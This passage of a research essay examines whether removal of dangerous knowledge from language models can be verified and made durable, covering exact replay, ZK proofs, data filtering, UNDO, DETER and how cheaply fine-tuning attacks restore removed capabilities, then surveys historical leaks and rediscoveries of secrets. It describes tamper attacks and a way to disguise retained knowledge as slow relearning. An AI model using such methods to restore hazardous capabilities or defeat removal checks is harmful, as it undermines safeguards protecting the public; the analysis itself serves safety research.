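Exact replay helps with one problem that Thudi and colleagues raised. They assumed that a verifier has to tolerate small errors. A verifier who can repeat a run bit for bit can insist on a perfect match, which should make it much harder for one log to fit two datasets, although true duplicates would still be interchangeable. So far this works on a single graphics processor with fixed software, whereas developers train large models on thousands of processors at once. The reference run and the replay also shared most of their code, so an error in that code could affect both and go unnoticed. Someone outside the company also has to hold the hashes from the original run, since they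 prove little if the company can change both the files and the hashes.

Exact replay works only if developers recorded the model's training in this way, so it can't be used on existing models that lack those records.

Abdullah X also tested a version of Llama with about a billion weights, trained on the invented authors from TOFU, and deleted 400 of the 4,000 examples. The replay was exact again, but the model's scores on questions about the deleted authors hardly changed. This is weak evidence about forgetting, because nobody had measured how much the model had learned about those authors. But it illustrates how a developer could fully prove that training data had been removed and still leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

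### The old copy

*ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) gets a cryptographic proof to work on a more useful model by avoiding retraining. In its setup, a company sends a model to people's phones, and each phone adapts the model to its owner's private data. If the company later wants the model to unlearn something, it publishes a list of weights to set to zero. Each phone zeroes those weights, adjusts the rest by a fixed formula to preserve what the model has learned about the owner, and proves, without revealing the weights, that it followed these steps.

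For an image-recognition model, the proof took about two hours and less than 0.7 gigabytes of memory. Maheri and colleagues estimate that proving a full retraining would take more than ten million times as long, or over 2,000 years. They state that the proof certifies only that the procedure was followed, and they measure forgetting in separate experiments.

They also say that an archived copy of the old model may remain on the phone, and they leave its deletion out of scope as a difficult problem of its own. Eisenhofer and colleagues do not address secure erasure either, and point to Perito and Tsudik's work on it. Abdullah X makes no claim about backups, caches or old checkpoints, and the replay method depends on keeping checkpoints.

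Maheri and colleagues instead offer "verifiable use," in which the company, once it has accepted the proof, can require every later answer or update to come from the certified model. This makes sense for a photo app, where the harm comes from a company continuing to use someone's data in its service. It helps much less with a model that could assist in building a weapon, because whoever has the archived copy can run it without a certificate.

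## Can a capability be removed so that regaining it costs as much as learning it afresh?

The natural way to judge how quickly an unlearned model regains a capability is to compare it with a model that was never trained on that capability. If the unlearned model picks up Korean again in 500 training steps, a model that had never seen Korean might learn it almost as fast. The second model has nothing to recover, so all the time it takes is learning time. A removal method can hardly do better than to make relearning equally slow, because an attacker then gains nothing from the model's earlier knowledge.

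A model never trained on a subject has still learned language and a good deal about neighbouring subjects, so it usually learns the missing one much faster than a network with random weights would. Learning the subject afresh can therefore take little training, even when removal has worked perfectly.

Unlearning after training usually falls well short of this standard. Most methods that meet it either intervene during training or rebuild much of the model afterwards.

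### Leaving the material out

The obvious way to get a model that never learned dangerous information is to train one without it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from a training set and trained several language models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter had two stages. The first was a list of keywords that a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on the unwanted subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training set. A small classifier then processed the rest and discarded those it classified as being on the unwanted subjects. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document with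 at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. They saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The researchers tested what the models knew with the biology questions in WMDP, but a model can score 46% on these by always choosing the longest answer. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

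They then trained the models on the unwanted material for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models, although it quickly undid circuit-breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text. One would expect these results if the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to unblock.

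But the filtered models still had part of the capability, because they could use the knowledge when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well, because they had kept the reading and reasoning skills needed to apply facts they lacked. Adding circuit-breaking prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with the supplied text defeated every safeguard the researchers tried.

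### Rebuilding a model from its own answers

Filtering can't help with a model that already exists, but Lee and colleagues found a possible remedy. In their experiment with Korean, a network that started from random weights learned to give the right answers without acquiring any hidden traces of the language.

Developers don't normally have a model to copy that was never trained on the unwanted material, so researchers tried using an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. The new network still relearned Korean much more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. This works because the new network learns only from the teacher's answers, so it doesn't pick up knowledge that doesn't affect them.

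Training a new network from random weights is expensive. The team's cheaper method, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha \beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the unlearned model's weights, and $N$ is a set of random numbers like those used to start training. The setting $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model to replace, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with both at 1 the weights are entirely random. The damaged copy then learns to imitate the unlearned model, usually until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the material to keep.

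Lee and colleagues score the result on a scale from plain unlearning to filtered retraining:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Each $P$ is a model's performance on the removed subject after a relearning attack. $R$ is 0 if UNDO does no better than unlearning alone, and 1 if it does as well as retraining on filtered data. More damage raised both $R$ and the computing power needed to repair the model. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched filtered retraining with 60–80% of the computing power. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

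Those results come from the small models in the Korean and arithmetic tests. The team also tried UNDO on Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion weights, to remove knowledge of hazardous biology and hacking. It slowed relearning, but the model's score on the general exam MMLU fell by almost 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that UNDO reaches the never-trained standard on a model of useful size. Spending 60% of the training cost on UNDO would also be very expensive for a leading model. The method makes more sense for developers who already plan to train a smaller, cheaper model on a larger one's answers, because they can run unlearning on the larger model first at little extra cost.

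### Filtering words instead of documents

If an article about greenhouses contains one sentence about food poisoning, a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or remove both. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" could mean a computer virus. In the most effective version, a placeholder replaces each unwanted token. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

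Their main number is a ratio of computing power:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute used to train the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss}}$$

For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. The model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored close to chance on two medical exams but became only slightly worse at biology.

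The slowdown measures how little medicine the model knows, not how hard it is to teach. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text as the model treated with RMU to catch up with the unfiltered one, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much. Token filtering was therefore about nine times as resistant to relearning as document filtering, a far smaller gap than the one between their 7,000-fold and 30-fold slowdowns.

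### Confining knowledge to part of the network

Every filter misses some of the text it is meant to remove. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead let the model learn from the unwanted text but reserve a small part of each layer for that knowledge. Text labelled as unwanted can change only the reserved weights, which the developer sets to zero at the end of training.

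Unlabelled text on the same subject also tends to change the reserved weights, probably because the model already uses them for that subject. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million tokens of it.

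They then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and used localization to remove its knowledge of biology. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to get back to the level of an unfiltered model, compared with 13 million after RMU. Models that had been trained on filtered data from the start needed about as many, 85 million if the filter had removed only biology articles and 92 million if it had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

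The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion), so relearning took about two thirds as much biology text as the original training. Few results come closer to making a removed capability as hard to regain as to learn afresh. But the model was too small to answer questions about hazardous biology, so Shilov and colleagues could measure only how well it predicted text.

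Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related method in larger models, with 50 million to 5 billion weights. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, they gave each sensitive subject its own detachable module. The subjects were also more realistic, and included virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Removing a module had almost the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. However, their relearning test used only about half a million tokens, and they expect that training on substantially more would partly restore what was removed.

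Modules are meant to let a developer offer a sensitive capability to trusted users and withhold it from everyone else. They also mean that destroying a capability is again a matter of destroying a file. In Roland and colleagues' 800-million-weight model, each module had 49 million weights, which would take up about 98 megabytes at two bytes per weight. Anyone who kept a copy of that file and the rest of the model could restore the capability without any training.

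### Slower than learning afresh

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond the never-trained standard. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text and, at regular intervals during training, adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting the most strongly medical documents. This reversed training can wreck a finished model, but mixing it with ordinary training did little harm to the model's general ability.

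They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers. The table also gives each count as a share of the model's original training, which was about 20 tokens per weight.

| Weights in the model | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Share of original training | Tokens needed after DETER | Share of original training |
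|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.006% | 0.39 million | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.003% | 0.47 million | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.001% | 1.58 million | 0.015% |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | 2.09 million | 0.010% |

DETER raised the requirement threefold at the smallest model size and about twentyfold at the largest. Glarou and Jaggi see this as a sign that the method improves with scale. But the text needed to undo DETER didn't grow as a share of original training. The ratio grew because filtered models became much easier to teach, relative to their size.

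A model can take longer to relearn suppressed knowledge than a model that never had it takes to learn it, probably because the attacker has to undo the suppression first. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in small networks trained on artificial grammars. After further training had suppressed some of the rules, the networks took longer to relearn those at the lowest level than a network with random weights took to learn them. The effect appeared only at that level. Since these networks had once known the rules, slow relearning can't prove that a model never had the knowledge.

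The extra resistance is also worth less than it appears, because an attacker can choose where to start. If someone else has released a model of similar ability without the suppression, the cost of getting the capability is only

$$C = \min(C_{\text{suppressed}},\ C_{\text{other}})$$

where $C_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the cost of retraining the suppressed model and $C_{\text{other}}$ is the cost of teaching the other one. Going beyond the never-trained standard helps only as long as no easier starting point is available.

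### Why relearning speed is weak proof

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons for verifiers not to use the never-trained standard as a test that certifies a removal if the model relearns slowly enough.

They begin with the strict definition of removal that Deeb and Roger used, in which nothing about the answer can be worked out from the model. Even this doesn't guarantee slow relearning. Imagine a model with a single weight, $a$, which it multiplies by an input $x$ that is either 1 or −1. The right answer is $x$ itself. If $a = 0$, the model always answers 0 and reveals nothing. Its loss is

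$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2$$

The slope at $a = 0$ is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1, which makes every answer correct. One step was enough, even though the model started with no information about the answers, because everything else the task required was already in place. Real models are far more complicated, but a model trained on filtered data also has most of what it needs to learn the missing subject.

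Rosati and colleagues then tested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They changed some of the weights to alter how fast the models learned from further training, without changing any of their answers. After a brief attack, the filtered model's accuracy on the questions it was trained on was 58.5% without this change and 69.3% with it. The unfiltered model's accuracy was 68.9%. The opposite change made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

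They conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues found is an artefact of how the weights happened to be written. Their own figures don't fully support this. On questions held back from training, which are a better measure of knowledge, the change raised the filtered model's accuracy from 45.3% to 54.0%, still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%. The margins of error are wide, though, because each attack was run only three times. The attack also lasted only 293 steps, compared with about 10,000 in the original.

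The result still means that a verifier can't treat slow relearning alone as proof that knowledge is gone. A dishonest developer could make a model that has the knowledge relearn it as slowly as one that never had it, without changing any of the model's answers. Deeb and Roger's test with held-back facts can still catch failed removals.

### What an attacker would pay

The attacks on *DETER* and *Deep Ignorance* used very different amounts of text, but both were tiny compared with the original training:

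$$\text{DETER: } \frac{2.09 \text{ million}}{20.6 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.01\%, \qquad \text{Deep Ignorance: } \frac{305 \text{ million}}{550 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.055\%$$

The two token counts measure different things, so they don't show that *Deep Ignorance* is five times as secure. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues ran an attack with a fixed length of 305 million tokens and measured accuracy on exam questions, so their figure doesn't show when the model caught up.

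The amount of training needed to regain a capability can depend more on the level of performance that counts as regaining it than on the method used to remove it. Undoing plain filtering took at least 85 million tokens in Shilov and colleagues' model with 254 million weights, but only 0.12 million in Glarou and Jaggi's model with 224 million. Part of the reason is probably the unfiltered model that each filtered model had to match. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of text they used in the test, Wikipedia articles on biology, so it set a high standard. Glarou and Jaggi's had trained on web pages, so a little training on medical papers may have been enough to match it. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the fastest training settings they could find for each model.

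Regaining a removed capability can cost little money. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one full run of the *Deep Ignorance* attack would cost about $50 in computing time. They also ran their own experiments, filtering viral proteins out of the training data for models that predict protein sequences. The filtering worked, especially in larger models, but fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model, with 3 billion weights.

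At Maiwald and colleagues' prices, undoing DETER would cost about four cents. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training 1.03 billion weights on 2.09 million tokens takes about $1.3 \times 10^{16}$ operations, which one Nvidia H100 chip could do in around 40 seconds. Undoing the filtering alone would cost a fifth of a cent. DETER therefore raises the cost twentyfold, but both sums are negligible.

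Regaining a capability would cost more in a larger model. If the share stayed at 0.01% for a model that cost $300 million to train, the attacker would pay about $30,000, which might stop a hobbyist but not a government. Nobody knows whether the share would stay the same. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to catch up, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models. One difference is that Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same amount of data, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

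The evidence also comes from stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford used medicine, as did Glarou and Jaggi, and the WMDP questions cover fairly harmless biology related to weapons. The largest model in these studies has 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and O'Brien and colleagues say theirs can't compete with other open models of the same size.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker's main obstacle could be getting good training material, rather than paying for computing time. They point out that making the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000, or 4,000 times as much as the computing time for one attack. Material on genuinely dangerous subjects could be even harder to assemble. This offers little protection for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are already public. A developer can remove knowledge from a model about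 as thoroughly as if the model had never had it, but the cost of restoring that knowledge depends largely on who else has the material.

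## How often has secret technical knowledge leaked or been found again?

Destroying a model or a weapons file achieves little if somebody else soon has the same knowledge. They might get it through a leak, when a spy steals it or an official releases it by mistake, or they might rediscover it independently, without access to the original. Good security can prevent leaks, and a thorough search may find the stray copies that make them possible, but neither prevents rediscovery.

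Historians know of many cases in which secret technical knowledge leaked or was found again, but these cases alone don't establish how often either happens. The few people who have tried to measure the rate have reached very different answers.

### Leaks

Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Carrigan (2007) notes in *Learning to build the bomb* that the Soviet Union used stolen blueprints and other documents in its early nuclear experiments. The bomb it tested in August 1949 was a close copy of the American one.

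Fuchs confessed in 1950, but by 1960 the public still knew of only two of the four Los Alamos spies identified so far. It learned about Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, in the mid-1990s, when the US government released decrypted Soviet telegrams. Historians identified the fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, in 2019.

Secrets can also leak in many small pieces that somebody eventually puts together. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and relied largely on open sources, along with interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued, and in March a federal judge barred publication.

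During the case, similar information kept turning up. A researcher found a mistakenly declassified weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that set out much the same ideas. The government then dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared that November. By suing, the government had also confirmed that Morland was at least partly right, which readers could not have known from the article alone.

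Officials have made similar mistakes on a larger scale. In the 1990s the US government sped up the release of old records. Congress worried that nuclear secrets had been released with ordinary files, and ordered the Department of Energy to check. By 2006 the department's reviewers had checked more than 200 million pages that other agencies had already declassified, and had withdrawn about 6,600 of them, or one in 30,000. Most of the withdrawn pages concerned matters such as the past numbers and locations of weapons.

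### Found again in the open

The best-dated rediscoveries come from cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, because the people who got there first later said so.

Public-key cryptography lets two people exchange encrypted messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps private the only key that can unlock it. James Ellis of Britain's GCHQ proposed the idea in 1970, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson soon found practical methods, but GCHQ kept the work secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the idea in 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. The following year, a team at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks and called it RSA.

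Differential cryptanalysis attacks a cipher by encrypting many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studying how those differences affect the encrypted versions, which can reveal information about the key. A team at IBM knew the technique by 1974, when it was designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, and made the cipher resistant to the attack. IBM kept the technique secret after discussions with the US National Security Agency. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, published it in 1990.

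| Knowledge | Found in secret | Found in the open | Gap | When the public learned of the earlier discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | 1970, GCHQ | 1976 | 6 years | 1997 |
| The method now called RSA | 1973, GCHQ | 1977 | 4 years | 1997 |
| The method now called Diffie–Hellman | 1974, GCHQ | 1976 | 2 years | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974, IBM | 1990 | 16 years | 1994 |

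The gaps probably depend on how many capable people wanted the answer. Computer networks were spreading in the 1970s, and their users needed a way to agree on keys. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, worked out a related scheme of his own in 1974. Far fewer people outside government were trying to break modern ciphers, so fewer were likely to rediscover IBM's secret.

IBM's secret had also left a trace in the design of the Data Encryption Standard. Biham and Shamir found the standard surprisingly resistant to their attack, and small changes to its design made it much weaker. Anyone who had wondered earlier why IBM chose that design might have found the technique sooner. Someone who destroys a secret document may similarly leave behind products that reflect its contents.

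### Knowing that it can be done

In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to his work on nuclear fission. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading Western researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He correctly concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin. Soviet intelligence already had documents from London about the British bomb project, so it is hard to say how much difference his letter made. But although withholding the papers had protected the Western physicists' results, their absence from the journals was enough for Flerov to infer that the secret work existed.

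Two decades later a US weapons laboratory tested how far people could get toward designing a bomb if they knew that one was possible but had no secret information. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the records the government has released about this Nth Country Experiment. Analysts used "Nth country" for whichever state might get the bomb next. In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics, to design a weapon from open literature. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

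They had libraries, computers and technical support, but they had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's expression could give them a hint. Anonymous bomb designers gave them important help by calculating the results of experiments they described in writing, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026).

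The work was supposed to take one year but took three, with about three person-years of effort. The physicists chose the harder of the two basic types of bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem. They thought they could have finished the simpler one much sooner. They said they lacked the manpower and experience of wartime Los Alamos, but knew that a bomb was possible and had two decades of published research to draw on.

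Their success is less clear than most retellings suggest. Livermore treated the experiment as a success. In a State Department memo, *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, Robert Fulton called the design workable and saw fairly serious implications for arms control. Decades later, Dobson recalled that James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at the laboratory, had told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

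The written assessment from 1967 is more sceptical. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) quotes a critique by F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain in the original report. The laboratory's calculations used computer codes the young physicists didn't have and differed from some of their figures, and Eby and Germain considered the physicists' confidence in the expected yield "unwarranted". The historian Alex Wellerstein notes that nothing in the report implies anyone else expected the design to work as planned. The government has blacked out most of the technical discussion, so outsiders can't tell whether the critics expected a weaker explosion or none at all.

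The experiment also tested only whether the physicists could design a weapon. Nobody built it or had to obtain plutonium, and the physicists estimated in their report that the facilities for plutonium would cost $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run. The experiment didn't test whether a team could do without the skills that people learn only by building things. The physicists were unusually able, in the top quarter of those with American doctorates. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not.

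Even if the United States had burned every classified bomb design in 1964, the young physicists in the experiment could have continued their reading, because they weren't using any of those designs. They would have lost only the answers they got from the anonymous designers.

### Wartime patents

To estimate how often secrets get out, researchers need a large set of secrets that weren't chosen because they got out. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses such a set from the US patent office. During the Second World War, the office ordered about 11,200 patent applications into secrecy, roughly one in 25 of those filed. They covered inventions such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. Inventors who disclosed their work risked two years in prison. The government lifted nearly all the orders together on 30 November 1945.

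Gross used new technical vocabulary as a tracer. He took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the title of a patent filed between 1940 and 1945, and measured how often each of them appeared in other patents between 1935 and 1955. Leaving out a term for applications that officials had reviewed but not made secret, his model is

$$f_{it} = \beta_t S_i + \alpha_i + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $f_{it}$ is the share of non-secret patents that used stem $i$ in year $t$, and $S_i$ is 1 if the stem came from a secret patent and 0 if it came from an open one. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for some stems being more common than others, $\delta_t$ accounts for changes that affected all stems in a given year, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient $\beta_t$ measures the extra use, in year $t$, of words from secret patents.

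If secrets had been leaking into print, $\beta_t$ should have started to rise during the war. It showed no difference until 1945, then jumped and stayed high for at least ten years. Gross found the same pattern in books that Google has scanned. Words from applications that officials had considered keeping secret but left open showed no such jump in those books, which suggests that lifting the secrecy orders caused the jump.

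This is good evidence that the technology stayed out of print, but spying on secret applications would not show up in Google's books. The method would also miss someone who reinvented a device and gave it another name. If a second inventor had tried to patent the same device, the patent office would probably have made that application secret too. The test also covered a short period, since most orders lasted only a few years. Gross left out the atomic bomb project, whose patents stayed secret after 1945 and where spying is best documented.

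The secrecy orders slowed other inventors down. Patents kept secret for longer were less likely to be cited by patents filed three or four years after them, but the difference then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions rather than a permanent loss of knowledge.

### Hidden software flaws

Software flaws provide something closer to a measurement of rediscovery. A flaw sits in a program that anyone can examine, so two people can find it independently. Intelligence agencies keep some flaws secret so they can use them to break into computers. Whether that is wise depends partly on how soon someone else will find the same flaws.

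*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart for the research organisation RAND, uses 14 years of records from a private group that looked for software flaws and wrote programs to take advantage of them. The records covered more than 200 of these programs, known as exploits. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.8% of the flaws in the group's stockpile. In a typical 90-day period, they found and disclosed 0.9%.

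Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined 2,679 flaws reported to the makers of four widely used programs and found that 340 of them, or 12.7%, had a second report from somebody else.

| Flaws studied | Found by others within about three months | Found by others within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Private stockpile (Ablon and Bogart) | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Chrome web browser (Herr and colleagues) | 9.5% | 10.2% |
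| Android phone software (Herr and colleagues) | 20.2% | 21.9% |

The results probably differ mainly because the two teams studied different flaws and different finders. Ablon and Bogart asked how often the public caught up with a skilled group that chose flaws for use in operations. They suggest that such groups use different techniques from other researchers and look for different flaws from the ones those researchers report. Herr and colleagues counted any two finders, whatever their skill, and many of the flaws they studied came from programs that pay people for reports. Flaws that are easy to find are likely to be reported more than once.

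Both figures are less certain than they look. Herr and colleagues had to revise theirs because some apparent duplicates in the Chrome records came from Google's own automatic testing or from the same person reporting twice. The correction lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. Other problems make their rates too low. Hardly anyone reports a flaw again once a fix is out, and criminals never report it. Official records can be incomplete even for a flaw as famous as Heartbleed, which affected software that protected much of the web's traffic. It went unnoticed for years until two teams found it within days of each other in 2014, but the records credit only one of them.

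RAND's figures don't fit together neatly either. Ablon and Bogart also estimate that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before the flaw behind it becomes public. If the risk were constant, the chance that it would become public within $t$ years would be

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-t/6.9}$$

For one year this comes to about 13%, more than twice the 5.8% and close to the overall rate that Herr and colleagues found. The two RAND figures measure slightly different things. The 5.8% is a median for the whole stockpile, while the average lifetime comes from a statistical model of the 127 exploits with good dates. The lifetimes may also include flaws that their finders published themselves. Even so, someone who quotes only the 5.8% is choosing the more reassuring figure. A representative of one company that sells exploits gave Motherboard a much shorter average lifetime, closer to one year, with a maximum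 of about three (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*).

All these numbers cover only discoveries that became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that this doesn't quite match critics' main worry about stockpiling. A hostile intelligence agency that found the same flaw would use it secretly, so both studies would count the flaw as unfound.

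The rate of rediscovery depends heavily on who else is looking, so a destroyed secret may stay lost for years if finding it took rare skill and few people search in that area. It may last only weeks if hundreds of people are paid to look. More than 60% of the rediscoveries of flaws in Chrome and Android happened within about a month. Both studies date from 2017, before AI systems could search code for flaws, and the rates are probably higher now.

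### Two AI companies, one theorem

AI development is a crowded field. Several companies train similar models on much the same public text and compete to reach the same results.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about how long a computer must take to solve certain logic puzzles (Novaknown, *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI*, 2026). This is a well-dated example of two organisations reaching the same hard result, though the result isn't dangerous in itself. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm does no better than trying every possibility on any puzzle that would fit in a computer's memory.

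Natalia Samoilova (2026), in a report for the Russian science magazine *N + 1*, describes the two results as independent. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), dates its model's discovery of the core algorithm to 16 October and reports no human input. That makes it unlikely that Anthropic worked backwards from OpenAI's announcement ten days later, but either company could still have heard that the other was making progress. Two teams rarely finish on the same day by chance, so the publication dates, at least, were probably linked. The models had also learned from much of the same mathematical literature, so they had much in common even without any contact.

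If the two efforts were independent, secrecy would have achieved very little. Even if Anthropic had deleted its model and proof on 16 October, the world would still have had the theorem ten days later.

An earlier case shows that a rumour can prompt a search for a result. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and are the subject of one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company began on 1 September, after its researchers heard that two of the prize problems had been solved. It put roughly 10,000 AI agents to work on the remaining problems, spent millions of dollars, and had a proof within a week.

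Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had their own result, and Buckmaster says OpenAI had heard about it before OpenAI's model produced its proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American (2026) that the company had not used the pair's prompt or proofs. Both statements could be true, because OpenAI could have worked out every step itself and still have benefited from hearing that the problem was within reach, much as the physicists at Livermore benefited from knowing that a bomb would work.

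A developer who wants to prove it has destroyed a dangerous model has to tell at least some outsiders that the model existed and why it was worth destroying. If that news spreads, competitors learn that such a model can be built. Keeping quiet would protect the secret better, but then nobody outside the company could verify the destruction.

### The falling cost of doing it again

A competitor can replace a destroyed model by training another that does the same things, even if its weights are different. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* estimated that the best open-weight models were only several months behind the best closed ones. If that holds for a dangerous capability, a developer who destroys the only model that has it delays the public release of a replacement by less than a year. But the estimate concerns general ability, and a model could match a rival's average scores without matching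 it in one narrow subject, especially if its developer had filtered that subject out of the training data.

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has also been falling, by about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, 750 times less. These are the costs of using an already trained model, so they show how cheaply people can use a capability once it is available again, but not what it costs to re-create.

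For training, an earlier study is more relevant. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, thanks to better methods alone. If that continued, the cost after $t$ months of a model that first cost $C_0$ would be

$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{-t/8}$$

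A model that cost $300 million to train would cost about $13 million to match after three years and $1.7 million after five, or less if chips also became cheaper. The halving time is uncertain, with the study's range running from about 5 to 14 months. At 14 months, matching the model after five years would still cost about $15 million. The study also measured how well models predict text, not whether they can do anything dangerous.

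These estimates also assume that the better methods spread, since a competitor who doesn't know them has to pay closer to the original price. But a company that destroys one model usually keeps publishing research, losing staff to rivals and selling access to its other models, all of which help others catch up.

### Secrets that held

Almost every case so far is a failure of secrecy, but that is partly because failures are easier to hear about. If a secret is still safe, nobody outside can put it on a list. Let $f$ be the share of all secrets that fail, $d_F$ the chance that the public hears of one that failed, and $d_H$ the chance that it hears of one that held. Then the share of failures among the known cases is

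$$s = \frac{f\,d_F}{f\,d_F + (1-f)\,d_H}$$

Suppose that only 20% of secrets fail, by leaking or being found again, and that the public hears of 90% of the failures but only 5% of the secrets that are kept. Failures then make up 82% of the known cases. A historian who took the known cases as typical would think secrets fail about four times as often as they do.

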